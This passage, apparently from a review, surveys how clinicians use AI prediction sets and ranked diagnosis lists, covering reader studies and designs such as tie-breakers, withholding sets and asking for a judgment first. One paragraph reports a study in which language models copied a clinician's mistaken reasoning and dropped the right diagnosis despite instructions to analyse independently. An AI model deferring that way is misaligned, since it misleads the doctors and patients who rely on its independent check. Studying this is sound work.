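Jones and colleagues gave each person advice on five questions, and the physicians in Pakistan worked through six cases, but doctors using a hospital system might see thousands of recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

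A single comparison of decisions with and without an aid would mix together several effects. In an invented example, doctors who have never used an aid are right 80% of the time. They are right 86% of the time when they first use it, but only 82% after 500 aided cases. The immediate effect is a gain of six points, the "habituation effect" is a loss of four, and the overall effect is a gain of two. If the experienced users then lose access to the aid and are right 77% of the time, the "skilling effect" is a loss of three points compared with never having used it. The habituation and skilling effects could just as well be gains if people learn from the aid.

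Wang and Baiocchi consider three ways behaviour might change over time. People may become more dependent on the aid, grow tired of its alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn when it is right. With prediction sets, dependence could mean that doctors stop thinking of unlisted diagnoses, and fatigue could mean that they stop reading long lists. Learning would be slow if failures were rare. With 95% coverage, the set would omit the true diagnosis in an average of only one case in 20, and the doctor would recognise the omission only after learning that diagnosis.

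A common trial design can hide such changes because it switches the aid on and off at random from case to case, so what a doctor learns from aided cases carries over into the unaided ones. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the aid throughout, giving others no aid, and having the rest start or stop at different times. They developed this design for aids that recommend a single decision, but a hospital could introduce prediction sets in the same staggered way and check whether doctors become less likely over time to name a disease that isn't in the set.

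## Do the findings hold for doctors shown lists of diagnoses?

Nearly everything known about how people use prediction sets comes from online volunteers. Doctors differ from them in ways that could make the sets more useful or less useful. A dermatologist knows far more about skin than a volunteer knows about identifying trucks in noisy photographs, so the model is less likely to be more accurate than its user. The dermatologist may also have information from the patient that the model lacks.

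Doctors also already use differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and shorten them as test results come in. This experience should make a prediction set easy to read, but it could also make doctors more likely to assume that an unlisted disease has been ruled out. Doctors often keep an unlikely disease on a differential because missing it would be dangerous, whereas standard conformal prediction leaves out any diagnosis whose score is too low, even a dangerous one such as melanoma.

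Most of the evidence on doctors comes from studies of ranked lists, which, like top-k lists, usually have a fixed length and no coverage guarantee. These studies can measure whether doctors benefit from seeing several suggestions and how often they abandon right answers, but not how they interpret a coverage figure or a change in set size.

### Ranked lists for skin conditions

In *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis...* (Jain, Way and colleagues, 2021), 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners reviewed 1,048 past cases, some with the tool's suggested conditions and some without. Physicians agreed with a panel of dermatologists in 48% of cases without the tool and 58% with it. For nurse practitioners, agreement rose from 46% to 58%.

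The tool added a median of five seconds per case for physicians and seven for nurse practitioners, a small delay for ten or twelve more agreements with the panel per 100 cases. But agreeing with a panel doesn't prove a diagnosis correct. Where a biopsy had settled whether a lesion was malignant, precancerous or benign, physicians gained only three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Each clinician saw each case only once, with or without the tool, so the study couldn't show how often someone abandoned a correct diagnosis with the tool.

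In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) had 302 readers from 41 countries, over half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions. The readers chose among seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with help. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the model's probability for each diagnosis. Seeing only the probability of malignancy did not help them name the disease.

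The model's accuracy was 80.3% on the full set of test images, but that set contained many ordinary moles, while the readers saw equal numbers of all seven conditions. When each condition counted equally, the model's accuracy was 77.7%, so a typical reader with help did about as well as the model alone. Tschandl and colleagues did find complementarity when they pooled many readers' answers and added the model's probabilities. The combined answers were right for 81.0% of images, compared with 76.9% for the model on the same images, but a clinic with one dermatologist could not get that gain.

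Readers took an average of 5.6 seconds to answer alone and another 4.6 seconds to answer again with the probabilities. These figures don't show how long readers would have taken with the probabilities from the start. Readers took 16.5 seconds with a third display, which showed similar images with known diagnoses and did not improve accuracy. They looked at fewer of its images as the test went on.

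Experience affected how people used the help more than how accurate the help was. The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the most experienced changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4% when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident. If this holds for prediction sets, an expert could safely ignore the set in cases they find clear. But the most experienced group had only 15 readers, and they diagnosed images with no patient present.

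### When the list favours the wrong diagnosis

In a second experiment with 155 readers, Tschandl and colleagues altered the model's output on some images. Where the model had ranked the right diagnosis first, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong one ranked first instead. Readers had a median gain of 9.5% with the normal output and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output, compared with their unaided answers. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, by Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, describes both novices and experts as susceptible to wrong output. The mammography experiment with wrong suggestions had a similar result.

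The display always listed all seven conditions, including the correct one, so its coverage as a prediction set was 100%. Readers still gave up correct answers because the probabilities were higher for other conditions. Coverage therefore offers little protection if the display also ranks the labels and the ranking is wrong.

The readers' other choices help explain this. When they changed a diagnosis, they almost always switched to the model's first choice. When they kept a diagnosis that wasn't the model's first choice, the model had usually ranked it second or third. They seem to have treated the top few conditions as an informal prediction set and doubted their own answer if it fell outside. A conformal set would make that boundary explicit, which could reassure a doctor whose diagnosis is on the list and put more pressure on one whose diagnosis is missing.

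A single answer from an AI can have a similar effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), dermatologists chose between two possible answers for images of skin lesions. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 39% of cases.

### Ten diagnoses for a difficult patient

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) came closest to studying real differential diagnosis in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They gave 20 internists 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, two internists each wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using web searches and reference works, and the other used AMIE, a Google medical language model that suggested ten diagnoses and answered questions.

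| Right diagnosis | Internists alone | After searching | After using AMIE | AMIE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Anywhere on the list | 33.6% | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Internists did better on both measures with AMIE than alone. They listed the right diagnosis more often with AMIE than with searching, but put it first about as often. Part of the gain may come from longer lists. Internists listed an average of 6.4 diagnoses alone, 6.9 after searching and 7.6 after using AMIE, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one. Someone who must choose one treatment may therefore gain less than the second row of the table suggests.

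Internists added the right diagnosis in 73 cases after using AMIE and dropped it in 11. After searching, they added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12. These counts imply that the right diagnosis was on about 94 of the original lists in the AMIE group, of which internists dropped it from about 12%, and on about 109 in the search group, of which they dropped it from about 11%. People evidently lose some right answers whenever they revise a list, and AMIE did not make this noticeably worse. Losses could be more common if internists had to give a single answer, because they can add AMIE's suggestion to a list without removing their own.

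The internists still did worse than AMIE alone, even though they had the images and tables from each case and AMIE had only the text. McDuff and colleagues report that the internists tended to stick to their first list, and suggest that having to write one before seeing AMIE's may have strengthened this tendency. The internists also filtered AMIE's suggestions, and discarding a correct one would also make them do worse than AMIE. Microsoft's comparison showed that newer systems are more accurate on such cases, so doctors now lose more accuracy by rejecting good suggestions.

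Doctors took 7.3 minutes to revise a list when they used AMIE and 7.2 when they searched, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the interface already contained the case description, which a doctor on a ward would have to write first.

AMIE's ten suggestions omitted the right diagnosis in 41% of cases. A conformal set with 90% coverage would have to list more than ten diagnoses on cases this hard, and the internists might have had to read dozens. The study therefore provides little evidence of how they would cope with such a set.

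### Are doctors still the stronger partner?

In skin diagnosis, the best specialists have a small lead over some models. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in a test with nine categories of lesion, dermatologists with over ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* puts the best of the three models at 72.2% and the oldest, a first-generation image network, at 56.7%.

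If errors are independent, then by the break-even formula, specialists would have to accept good advice from the best model 1.1 times as readily as bad advice. For the oldest model, the ratio would have to be 2.2. Berger and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.7, which would be high enough for the best model but too low for the oldest. A hospital that builds prediction sets on an old network could therefore worsen its best dermatologists' diagnoses while helping its trainees.

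Studies of AI help in general show the same difference between experts and generalists. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised the share of cancers caught by generalists from 64.6% to 92.5%, but the share caught by expert dermatologists only from 84.2% to 86.3%. The generalists also raised more false alarms. All of these studies used selected images, and *Man, Machine, or Both?* warns that lesions seen in a clinic are unselected and poorly lit, and may look nothing like the training data.

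One small part of the study by Tschandl and colleagues was closer to clinical practice. Eleven doctors reconsidered lesions they had earlier diagnosed in person, without being told that the patients were their own. With the model's probabilities, they named the right condition in 75.0% of cases, up from 55.6% at the original visit. They also changed 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions from removal to monitoring. This suggests that a model can help even doctors who have examined the patient, although a second look without the model might have helped too.

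### How clinicians might use a set

Clinicians have described uses for conformal sets, but there is little sign that they have tried them. Lu and colleagues interviewed two radiologists, a neurologist and a clinical fellow. One clinician described an emergency department where a doctor with 20 patients is waiting for radiology results. If an algorithm could identify three of the scans as normal with very high confidence, the doctor might discharge those patients after a brief look. This would save the wait for a radiologist, which is far longer than the seconds measured in the reader studies.

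Lu and colleagues inferred two uses for prediction sets from these accounts, ruling serious conditions in and ruling them out. They don't report that any of the four clinicians had worked with a prediction set. Two of the clinicians suggested that a system should sometimes hide low-confidence predictions. That would remove the longest sets, which are the ones that show a doctor that the model's confidence is low.

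Their test of whether the sets could rule out cancer used photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. Only patients without cancer were scored, and a set counted as correct if it listed none of the 11. This measures how often the sets could clear patients without cancer, but a doctor also needs to know how often they would wrongly clear someone who has it. As in the stroke example, an overall 90% guarantee gives little assurance about that error. Malignant conditions made up 13.7% of the images, so the sets could omit the true diagnosis for up to 73% of the malignant images and still meet the target.

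Showing that a miss rate is low takes many patients with the disease. If a hospital tested 59 such patients and found no misses, it could be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 patients and no misses. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* had too few severe cases to support an overall limit of 1% on severe errors for any of three kinds of medical image. The evidence did support a 5% limit for two of them.

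A third use of prediction sets is to identify which cases need a specialist. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied this to 794 prostate biopsies. The model alone made 14 mistakes about whether a biopsy contained cancer. Conformal sets built for 99.9% coverage omitted the correct answer once, but 22% of them listed both "benign" and "cancer", leaving those biopsies for a pathologist to decide.

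Olsson and colleagues then estimated how well the model and a pathologist would do together, but they assumed that the pathologist would judge the unclear biopsies with expert accuracy. No pathologist worked with the sets. The sets also exceeded their permitted error rate on slides from a different scanner, so a pathologist reading those slides would have received some wrong one-label sets with no sign that they were wrong.

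### Why high coverage can go with poor agreement

Doctors might expect a prediction set to list the diagnoses that experts would consider. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using 438 small images of cervical cells from women in rural Kenya. Four experts each labelled every image as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact (a flaw in the slide). The researchers compared the experts' different labels with the sets from three networks and three versions of conformal prediction.

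At a target of 95%, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of images, depending on the network and method. But across all settings tested, a set exactly matched the experts' labels only about 33% of the time.

Both results are possible because coverage checks one label, while an exact match checks all of them. Suppose that three experts call an image normal and the fourth calls it low-grade:

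| Prediction set | Contains the majority label | Matches the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | No, omits low-grade |
| Normal, artefact | Yes | No, wrong alternative |
| Normal, low-grade, high-grade | Yes | No, one label too many |
| Normal, low-grade | Yes | Yes |

All four sets count as successes for coverage, but only the last is a match. Raising coverage can reduce agreement with the experts, because longer sets include labels that no expert chose. With one network and method, sets averaging 2.47 labels had 97% coverage and matched the experts 18% of the time, while sets averaging 1.70 labels had 92% coverage and matched them 35% of the time.

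The sets showed how much uncertainty there was better than they showed which diagnoses were plausible. Hagos and colleagues report that, in the best case, a set had as many labels as the experts had given for 93% of images, but the same sets matched the experts' actual labels for only 29%. A doctor could correctly conclude from such a set that the image was ambiguous and then consider the wrong alternative.

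However, an exact match is a demanding test, because conformal prediction isn't designed to reproduce disagreements between experts. The four experts agreed only moderately with one another, so another four might not have matched their labels often either, but the study didn't include that comparison. The experts could also zoom out to see the surrounding cells, while the networks' only input was the small image.

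Most of the apparent conflict between the prostate study and the cervical study comes from what each one counted. In the prostate study, 23 pathologists graded 87 biopsies, and Olsson and colleagues found that sets built for 80% coverage included 83% of the pathologists' individual votes. That measure doesn't penalise extra labels, and it gives more weight to the grades that most pathologists chose. On the nearest equivalent measure, the cervical sets with a 95% target included between 68% and 79% of the experts' distinct labels.

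### What remains untested in doctors

Searches of PubMed and a large preprint archive for work since January 2025 found no study in which clinicians made diagnoses with conformal sets, though the searches were not exhaustive and one may exist. Earlier work had the same gap. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) found 14 papers on clinical uses of the method, most written without input from practising clinicians. A more recent tool for predicting how lung cancer patients will respond to treatment (*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*) has reached the stage of a prototype interface.

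The three main harms therefore remain untested in doctors using conformal sets, though evidence from ranked lists is more informative about some than others. It suggests that a short list of skin conditions adds seconds to a decision, but gives no reason to expect the same of a long set or one whose length varies between patients.

The results with altered probabilities show that a bad list, such as a weaker model might produce, can make doctors less accurate than they are unaided. But the right diagnosis was always on the screen in that test. Nobody appears to have given doctors sets that omit a diagnosis they had already got right and counted how many then abandoned it.

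Ranked lists have no coverage figure, so studies of them can't show whether doctors would misread one. Medical training might protect them from this mistake, because doctors regularly use tests with known error rates. It might also lead them to read "90% coverage" as the accuracy of a test for the patient in front of them.

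## Which designs reduce the risks, and what do they cost?

Most of the proposed remedies change when people see the model's answer, or in which cases they see it. Researchers have tried only some of them with prediction sets and real users:

| Design | Main harm it addresses | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the person's own list | Right answers lost to a weaker model | Prediction sets, 50 volunteers |
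| Have a second person settle disagreements | Following bad advice, rejecting good advice | Single yes-or-no answers, recombined from past studies |
| Withhold some sets | Long or misleading lists | Prediction sets, 60 volunteers; single recommendations, 455 volunteers |
| Match cases to experts | Uneven skill among users | Prediction sets, simulation only |
| Ask for a judgment first | Deference to the model | AI recommendations and diagnoses, not conformal sets |

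### Starting from the person's own list

An ordinary prediction set takes no account of what its user thinks. In the method that *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* proposes, the person first lists the answers they find plausible, and the model then removes some labels and adds others. If H(X) is the person's list and C(X) the final set, the designer chooses two limits:

- P(Y ∉ C(X) | Y ∈ H(X)) ≤ ε, so the model discards at most a share ε of the right answers that the person listed.
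- P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y ∉ H(X)) ≥ 1 − δ, so it recovers at least a share 1 − δ of those the person missed.

The paper proves that the smallest sets within these limits use two cutoffs, one for labels the person listed and another for all other labels. To find the cutoffs, the designer splits the calibration cases by whether the person's list contained the true label, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on each group, with an error rate of ε for cases where it did and δ for cases where it didn't.

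Suppose a dermatologist lists conditions B and D. A listed condition stays if its softmax is at least 0.05, and a new one enters if its softmax is at least 0.35:

| Condition | Softmax | On the dermatologist's list? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | No | Added |
| B | 0.12 | Yes | Kept |
| C | 0.30 | No | Left out |
| D | 0.03 | Yes | Removed |

The final set is A and B. An ordinary set with a cutoff of 0.20 would have been A and C, neither of which the dermatologist had suggested.

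Suppose the dermatologist's lists contain the right diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients, and the designer requires the model to discard at most 5% of those right diagnoses and recover at least 70% of the missing ones. On average, the model then removes at most 40 right diagnoses and adds at least 140, so coverage rises from 80% to at least 90%. In a test on very noisy photographs, starting lists of two labels contained the right label 80% of the time. The final sets contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 labels, while ordinary conformal sets averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage.

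A weaker model makes the sets longer. In a medical test that started with a single diagnosis, correct 71% of the time, GPT-5 and the less accurate GPT-4o both raised coverage to about 90%, but the sets averaged 1.59 diagnoses with GPT-5 and 2.84 with GPT-4o. Longer sets are a less serious problem than omitted right answers. The expert who is right 95% of the time gives 950 right answers per 1,000 cases. Ordinary sets with 90% coverage could omit 95 of those, while sets with ε at 2% would omit at most 19 on average.

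However, no live user worked with these sets. The photograph lists combined several people's answers, and the medical lists came from a rule-based program that diagnosed invented patients. The results therefore show that the sets improved, but not that anyone made better decisions with them. The method also needs the doctor's own lists for past cases. An expert who is right 95% of the time misses only 50 of every 1,000 cases, which leaves little data for setting the cutoff for additions. Like other limits on counterfactual harm, the method's limits hold only on average.

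A language model should score the diagnoses before it receives the doctor's list, because otherwise it may copy the doctor's mistakes instead of helping to catch them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 difficult cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they did without the clinician's reasoning, even though they were instructed to do their own analysis. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

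### Several rounds with the same person

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to conversations and tested it on people. Fifty volunteers each counted shapes, such as triangles, in 20 cluttered images. They saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant then showed its own set of possible counts, and the volunteers saw the image again for half a second and revised their range. The assistant showed one more set before they gave a final range.

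The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of three assistants. Two of the assistants differed only in how often they could omit a right answer that the volunteer already had. The stricter one could do so on 5% of images and the looser one on 30%. Volunteers with the looser assistant abandoned right answers more often. Because the assignment was random, this difference supports the conclusion that people give up right answers because a set omits them. Results from the stricter assistant also suggest this. Its volunteers abandoned a right answer 5.1% of the time when the set included it and 35.3% of the time when the set omitted it, though some of that gap may come from harder images, on which both the assistant and the volunteers were less sure.

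Sets also helped people who had started out wrong. With the looser assistant, volunteers found the right answer in 35.8% of these cases when the final set included it, compared with 6.4% when the set left it out.

The program adjusts its cutoffs after every case, loosening them after an error and tightening them slightly otherwise. Noorani and colleagues prove that after T cases the average error exceeds its target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), where η is the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1, this bound is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases. The proof needs no assumptions about how people behave, so the bound still holds if people come to rely on the assistant more or less over time.

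The program needs the right answer after each case, but a hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. Users also have to answer three times instead of once. Everyone in the experiment had an assistant, so the results don't show whether the extra rounds help more than spending the same time looking at the image without one.

### A second person in place of advice

Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

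Across the ten datasets, this tie-breaker design was more accurate than ordinary AI advice by an average of 4.45 percentage points, with gains from 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice when they received it directly.

When the AI was wrong, the scheme did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People who were right at first usually kept their answer when the AI's differed, but an independent tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The second person often gets the same cases wrong as the AI. The scheme still did better overall because the AI was right in most cases.

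The tie-breaker could look even better with the weaker model from the earlier example, which is right 70% of the time and advises a dermatologist who is right 90% of the time. Ordinary advice from that model would lower the dermatologist's accuracy to about 87%. If a second, equally good dermatologist breaks the ties and everyone's errors are independent, then in 1,000 cases the scheme corrects 63 of the 70 mistakes that the model could fix and loses 27 of the 270 right answers that the model contradicts, which raises accuracy to 93.6%. But if the second dermatologist sided with the model in a quarter of those 270 cases, the scheme would lose about 68 right answers, more than the 63 it gained.

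This design requires extra labour. A second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in 34% in the example. A department could reserve its most senior doctors for this role. In the data, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points over ordinary advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the tie, though part of that gain comes simply from asking a more accurate person.

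Berger and colleagues recombined answers that people had already given, so no one in these tests actually worked under the scheme. Every question also had only two possible answers, so a tie-breaker had to agree with one side. With 20 possible conditions, a second dermatologist might name one that neither side chose. The scheme could be adapted to call the second doctor only when the first doctor's answer falls outside the prediction set. For the expert with 95% accuracy and prediction sets with 90% coverage, that would happen in 95 to 145 of 1,000 cases.

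### Showing nothing

The break-even formula implies that a system should withhold its prediction set in cases where the model is much weaker than its user. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) built such a system in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. Its classifier has an extra output that leaves the case to the person, and it is trained to select that output when the person is likely to be right and the model isn't.

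If a designer simply hides the longest sets from an existing system, the stated coverage may be wrong for the sets that remain. Babbar and colleagues avoid this by removing similar cases from the calibration set before they choose the threshold. The remaining calibration cases are easier, which also allows a stricter threshold and therefore shorter sets. On photographs with 100 possible labels, withholding a fifth of the sets cut the average length of the others from 3.75 labels to 2.36 at the same 90% coverage. The designer needs about 25% more calibration cases to make up for those removed.

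In a test with 60 people and 15 photographs, those who saw ordinary sets were right 67% of the time. Those whose system withheld three of the sets and showed shorter ones for the other 12 photographs were right 76% of the time. The choice of photographs favoured withholding, because the researchers picked three for which the ordinary set omitted the right label. On the other 12, where both kinds of set contained the right label, accuracy was 88% with the shorter sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

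Those three photographs do show how badly a set can mislead. With the ordinary sets, 93% of people's answers to them were wrong labels from the set, even though participants were free to give an answer outside it.

Withholding advice may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with single recommendations, first in a pilot and then in a preregistered experiment in which 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. The control group received AI advice on every decision. The other group was told beforehand that the AI would advise selectively, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

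The 30% of people who rated their financial skill highest accepted that final advice 53% of the time if the system had withheld some earlier advice and 38% of the time if it hadn't. Everyone else accepted it 68% of the time with withholding and 73% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Withholding seems to have prevented fatigue in the confident group. When their own answer was wrong, confident people who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance in the other group rose from 61% to 67%.

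People responded differently depending on how skilled they thought they were. Their actual accuracy on the tasks didn't predict how they responded, so a hospital can't assume that its best doctors will react like the confident participants.

Accepting more advice was never harmful in this experiment, because every recommendation was sound. A confident expert could lose accuracy by accepting more advice from a weaker model. A real system would also withhold advice on hard cases instead of at random, and users might learn to treat missing advice as a warning.

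### Matching cases to experts

Two dermatologists with the same overall accuracy may be good at diagnosing different conditions. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses each expert's past record to decide whose judgment should count in each case. The record is a table that shows, for each true label, how often the expert gives each possible label.

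Each expert first answers the case alone. For each label in the conformal set, the program calculates how well that label would explain the experts' answers, given their records, and takes the best-supported label as a provisional answer. It then keeps only the experts whose answers would have had a probability above 50% if the provisional answer were true. Those experts choose again, this time only from the set, and the majority choice becomes the final answer.

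In simulations on small photographs with ten possible labels, a single expert was right 95.2% of the time and the best of the three classifiers 96.3%. One expert choosing from that classifier's prediction sets reached 97.7%, and the selection method with five experts reached 98.5%. The sets accounted for 2.5 of the 3.3 points gained over a single expert, and the other 0.8 required initial answers from four more people.

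This design takes a lot of expert time, because every expert has to judge every case before the program can choose among them. The simulation also assumed that experts make mistakes independently, which may not be true of doctors who trained together. No human made a second choice from the prediction sets, and each expert's record would have large gaps for rare diseases.

### Asking for a judgment first

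A simpler way to protect people's own judgment is to hide the set until they have answered. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting a suggestion without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people, who received single recommendations rather than sets. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations, but people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

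Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People who least like effortful thinking may need the most protection, but they were especially hard to help.

Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion don't clearly do better than doctors who see the AI's opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In both, a program combined the clinician's and the AI's assessments and pointed out where they disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The trial was too small to establish which order is better, but it gives no sign that judging first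 improves accuracy much.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's may not keep them independent. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's evidence agreed with the AI more closely than physicians who worked alongside it from the start. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups. The first group was five specialists and the second was three specialists and three residents, so the groups' makeup could explain the difference in agreement.

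The clearest drawback of making people decide before they see the list is the extra time. In the earlier calculation, a person needed 20 seconds to decide alone and four to weigh each listed label. With a two-label set at 90% coverage, someone who starts from the list takes about 10 seconds. Someone who must decide first takes 28 seconds, eight more than deciding alone.

People also dislike the added friction. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often frustrating or cumbersome to use. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to tolerate more friction than ordinary consumers. That seems reasonable for serious cases such as melanoma, but less so for the harmless moles a clinician may check dozens of times a day.

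### Changing the list itself

Lower coverage gives smaller sets. Suppose people pick the right label from 80% of the sets that contain it when coverage is 95%, and from 92% when coverage is 85%. If they are always wrong when the set omits the truth, as was nearly the case for the three misleading photographs, accuracy rises from 76.0% to 78.2%. But the number of patients whose set omits their diagnosis rises from 50 to 150 per 1,000, and an expert who would have recognised those diagnoses could easily end up worse off. The large photograph study of forced and free choice compared many thresholds with real users, and a clinic could do the same on a smaller scale. Equalising set size between groups involves a similar trade-off.

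Printing probabilities beside the labels shows people which ones the model rates as most likely. Researchers have tried this with ranked lists, including the list of seven skin conditions, where misleading probabilities made readers less accurate than they were without help. The design therefore makes sense only if someone has checked that the probabilities are calibrated for the clinic's own patients.

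A designer could also replace the overall coverage figure with one for similar cases, such as "70% for lesions of this type". This addresses the mistake of reading an average as a fact about one patient, and unlike calibrating each group separately, it doesn't make anyone's list longer. Volunteers who knew that a weaker model's sets had lower coverage took fewer answers from them, which suggests that people would use such a figure. Narrower types describe the patient better but leave fewer past cases from which to estimate coverage. With 200 cases of a given type, an estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and with 50 cases, about 13.

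### A check before deployment

A hospital can find most of these problems by testing its doctors on past cases with confirmed diagnoses. Each doctor diagnoses some cases alone and others with the prediction sets, and every case is diagnosed both ways by different doctors. The hospital can then compare accuracy and time with and without the sets.

To count how often doctors switch from a right answer to a wrong one, a study must also have them answer each case before and after seeing the prediction set. Answering first may change how doctors use the set, so some should see it immediately, as they would in practice, to check that overall accuracy is similar.

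Questionnaires about trust can't replace measurements of accuracy. In Babbar and colleagues' first study, of 30 people, users rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10 with prediction sets and 5.9 with a single answer, although accuracy was 76% with both.

The results need breaking down by set size, as these invented figures for 1,000 cases show:

| Labels in the set | Cases | Right alone | Right with set | Right answers lost | Change in time per case |
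|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 540 | 560 | 10 | 3 seconds faster |
| 2 or 3 | 300 | 210 | 225 | 15 | 2 seconds slower |
| 4 or more | 100 | 60 | 50 | 18 | 12 seconds slower |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 835 | 43 | No change |

The bottom row shows 25 more correct diagnoses with no added time, but sets of four or more labels make doctors both slower and less accurate. If the hospital withheld those sets and nothing else changed, 845 diagnoses would be correct and the average case would take 1.2 seconds less than without the system. The hospital would then have to recalibrate the system. It would also have to repeat the test on new cases, because doctors may treat the remaining sets differently once some are missing.

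Tests need the same breakdown by patient group and by doctor group. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that a test on a mixed group of users can show no average effect while the system helps some and hurts others. Each group also needs enough cases, because finding no lost answers in a few dozen cases can't show that the true rate is low.
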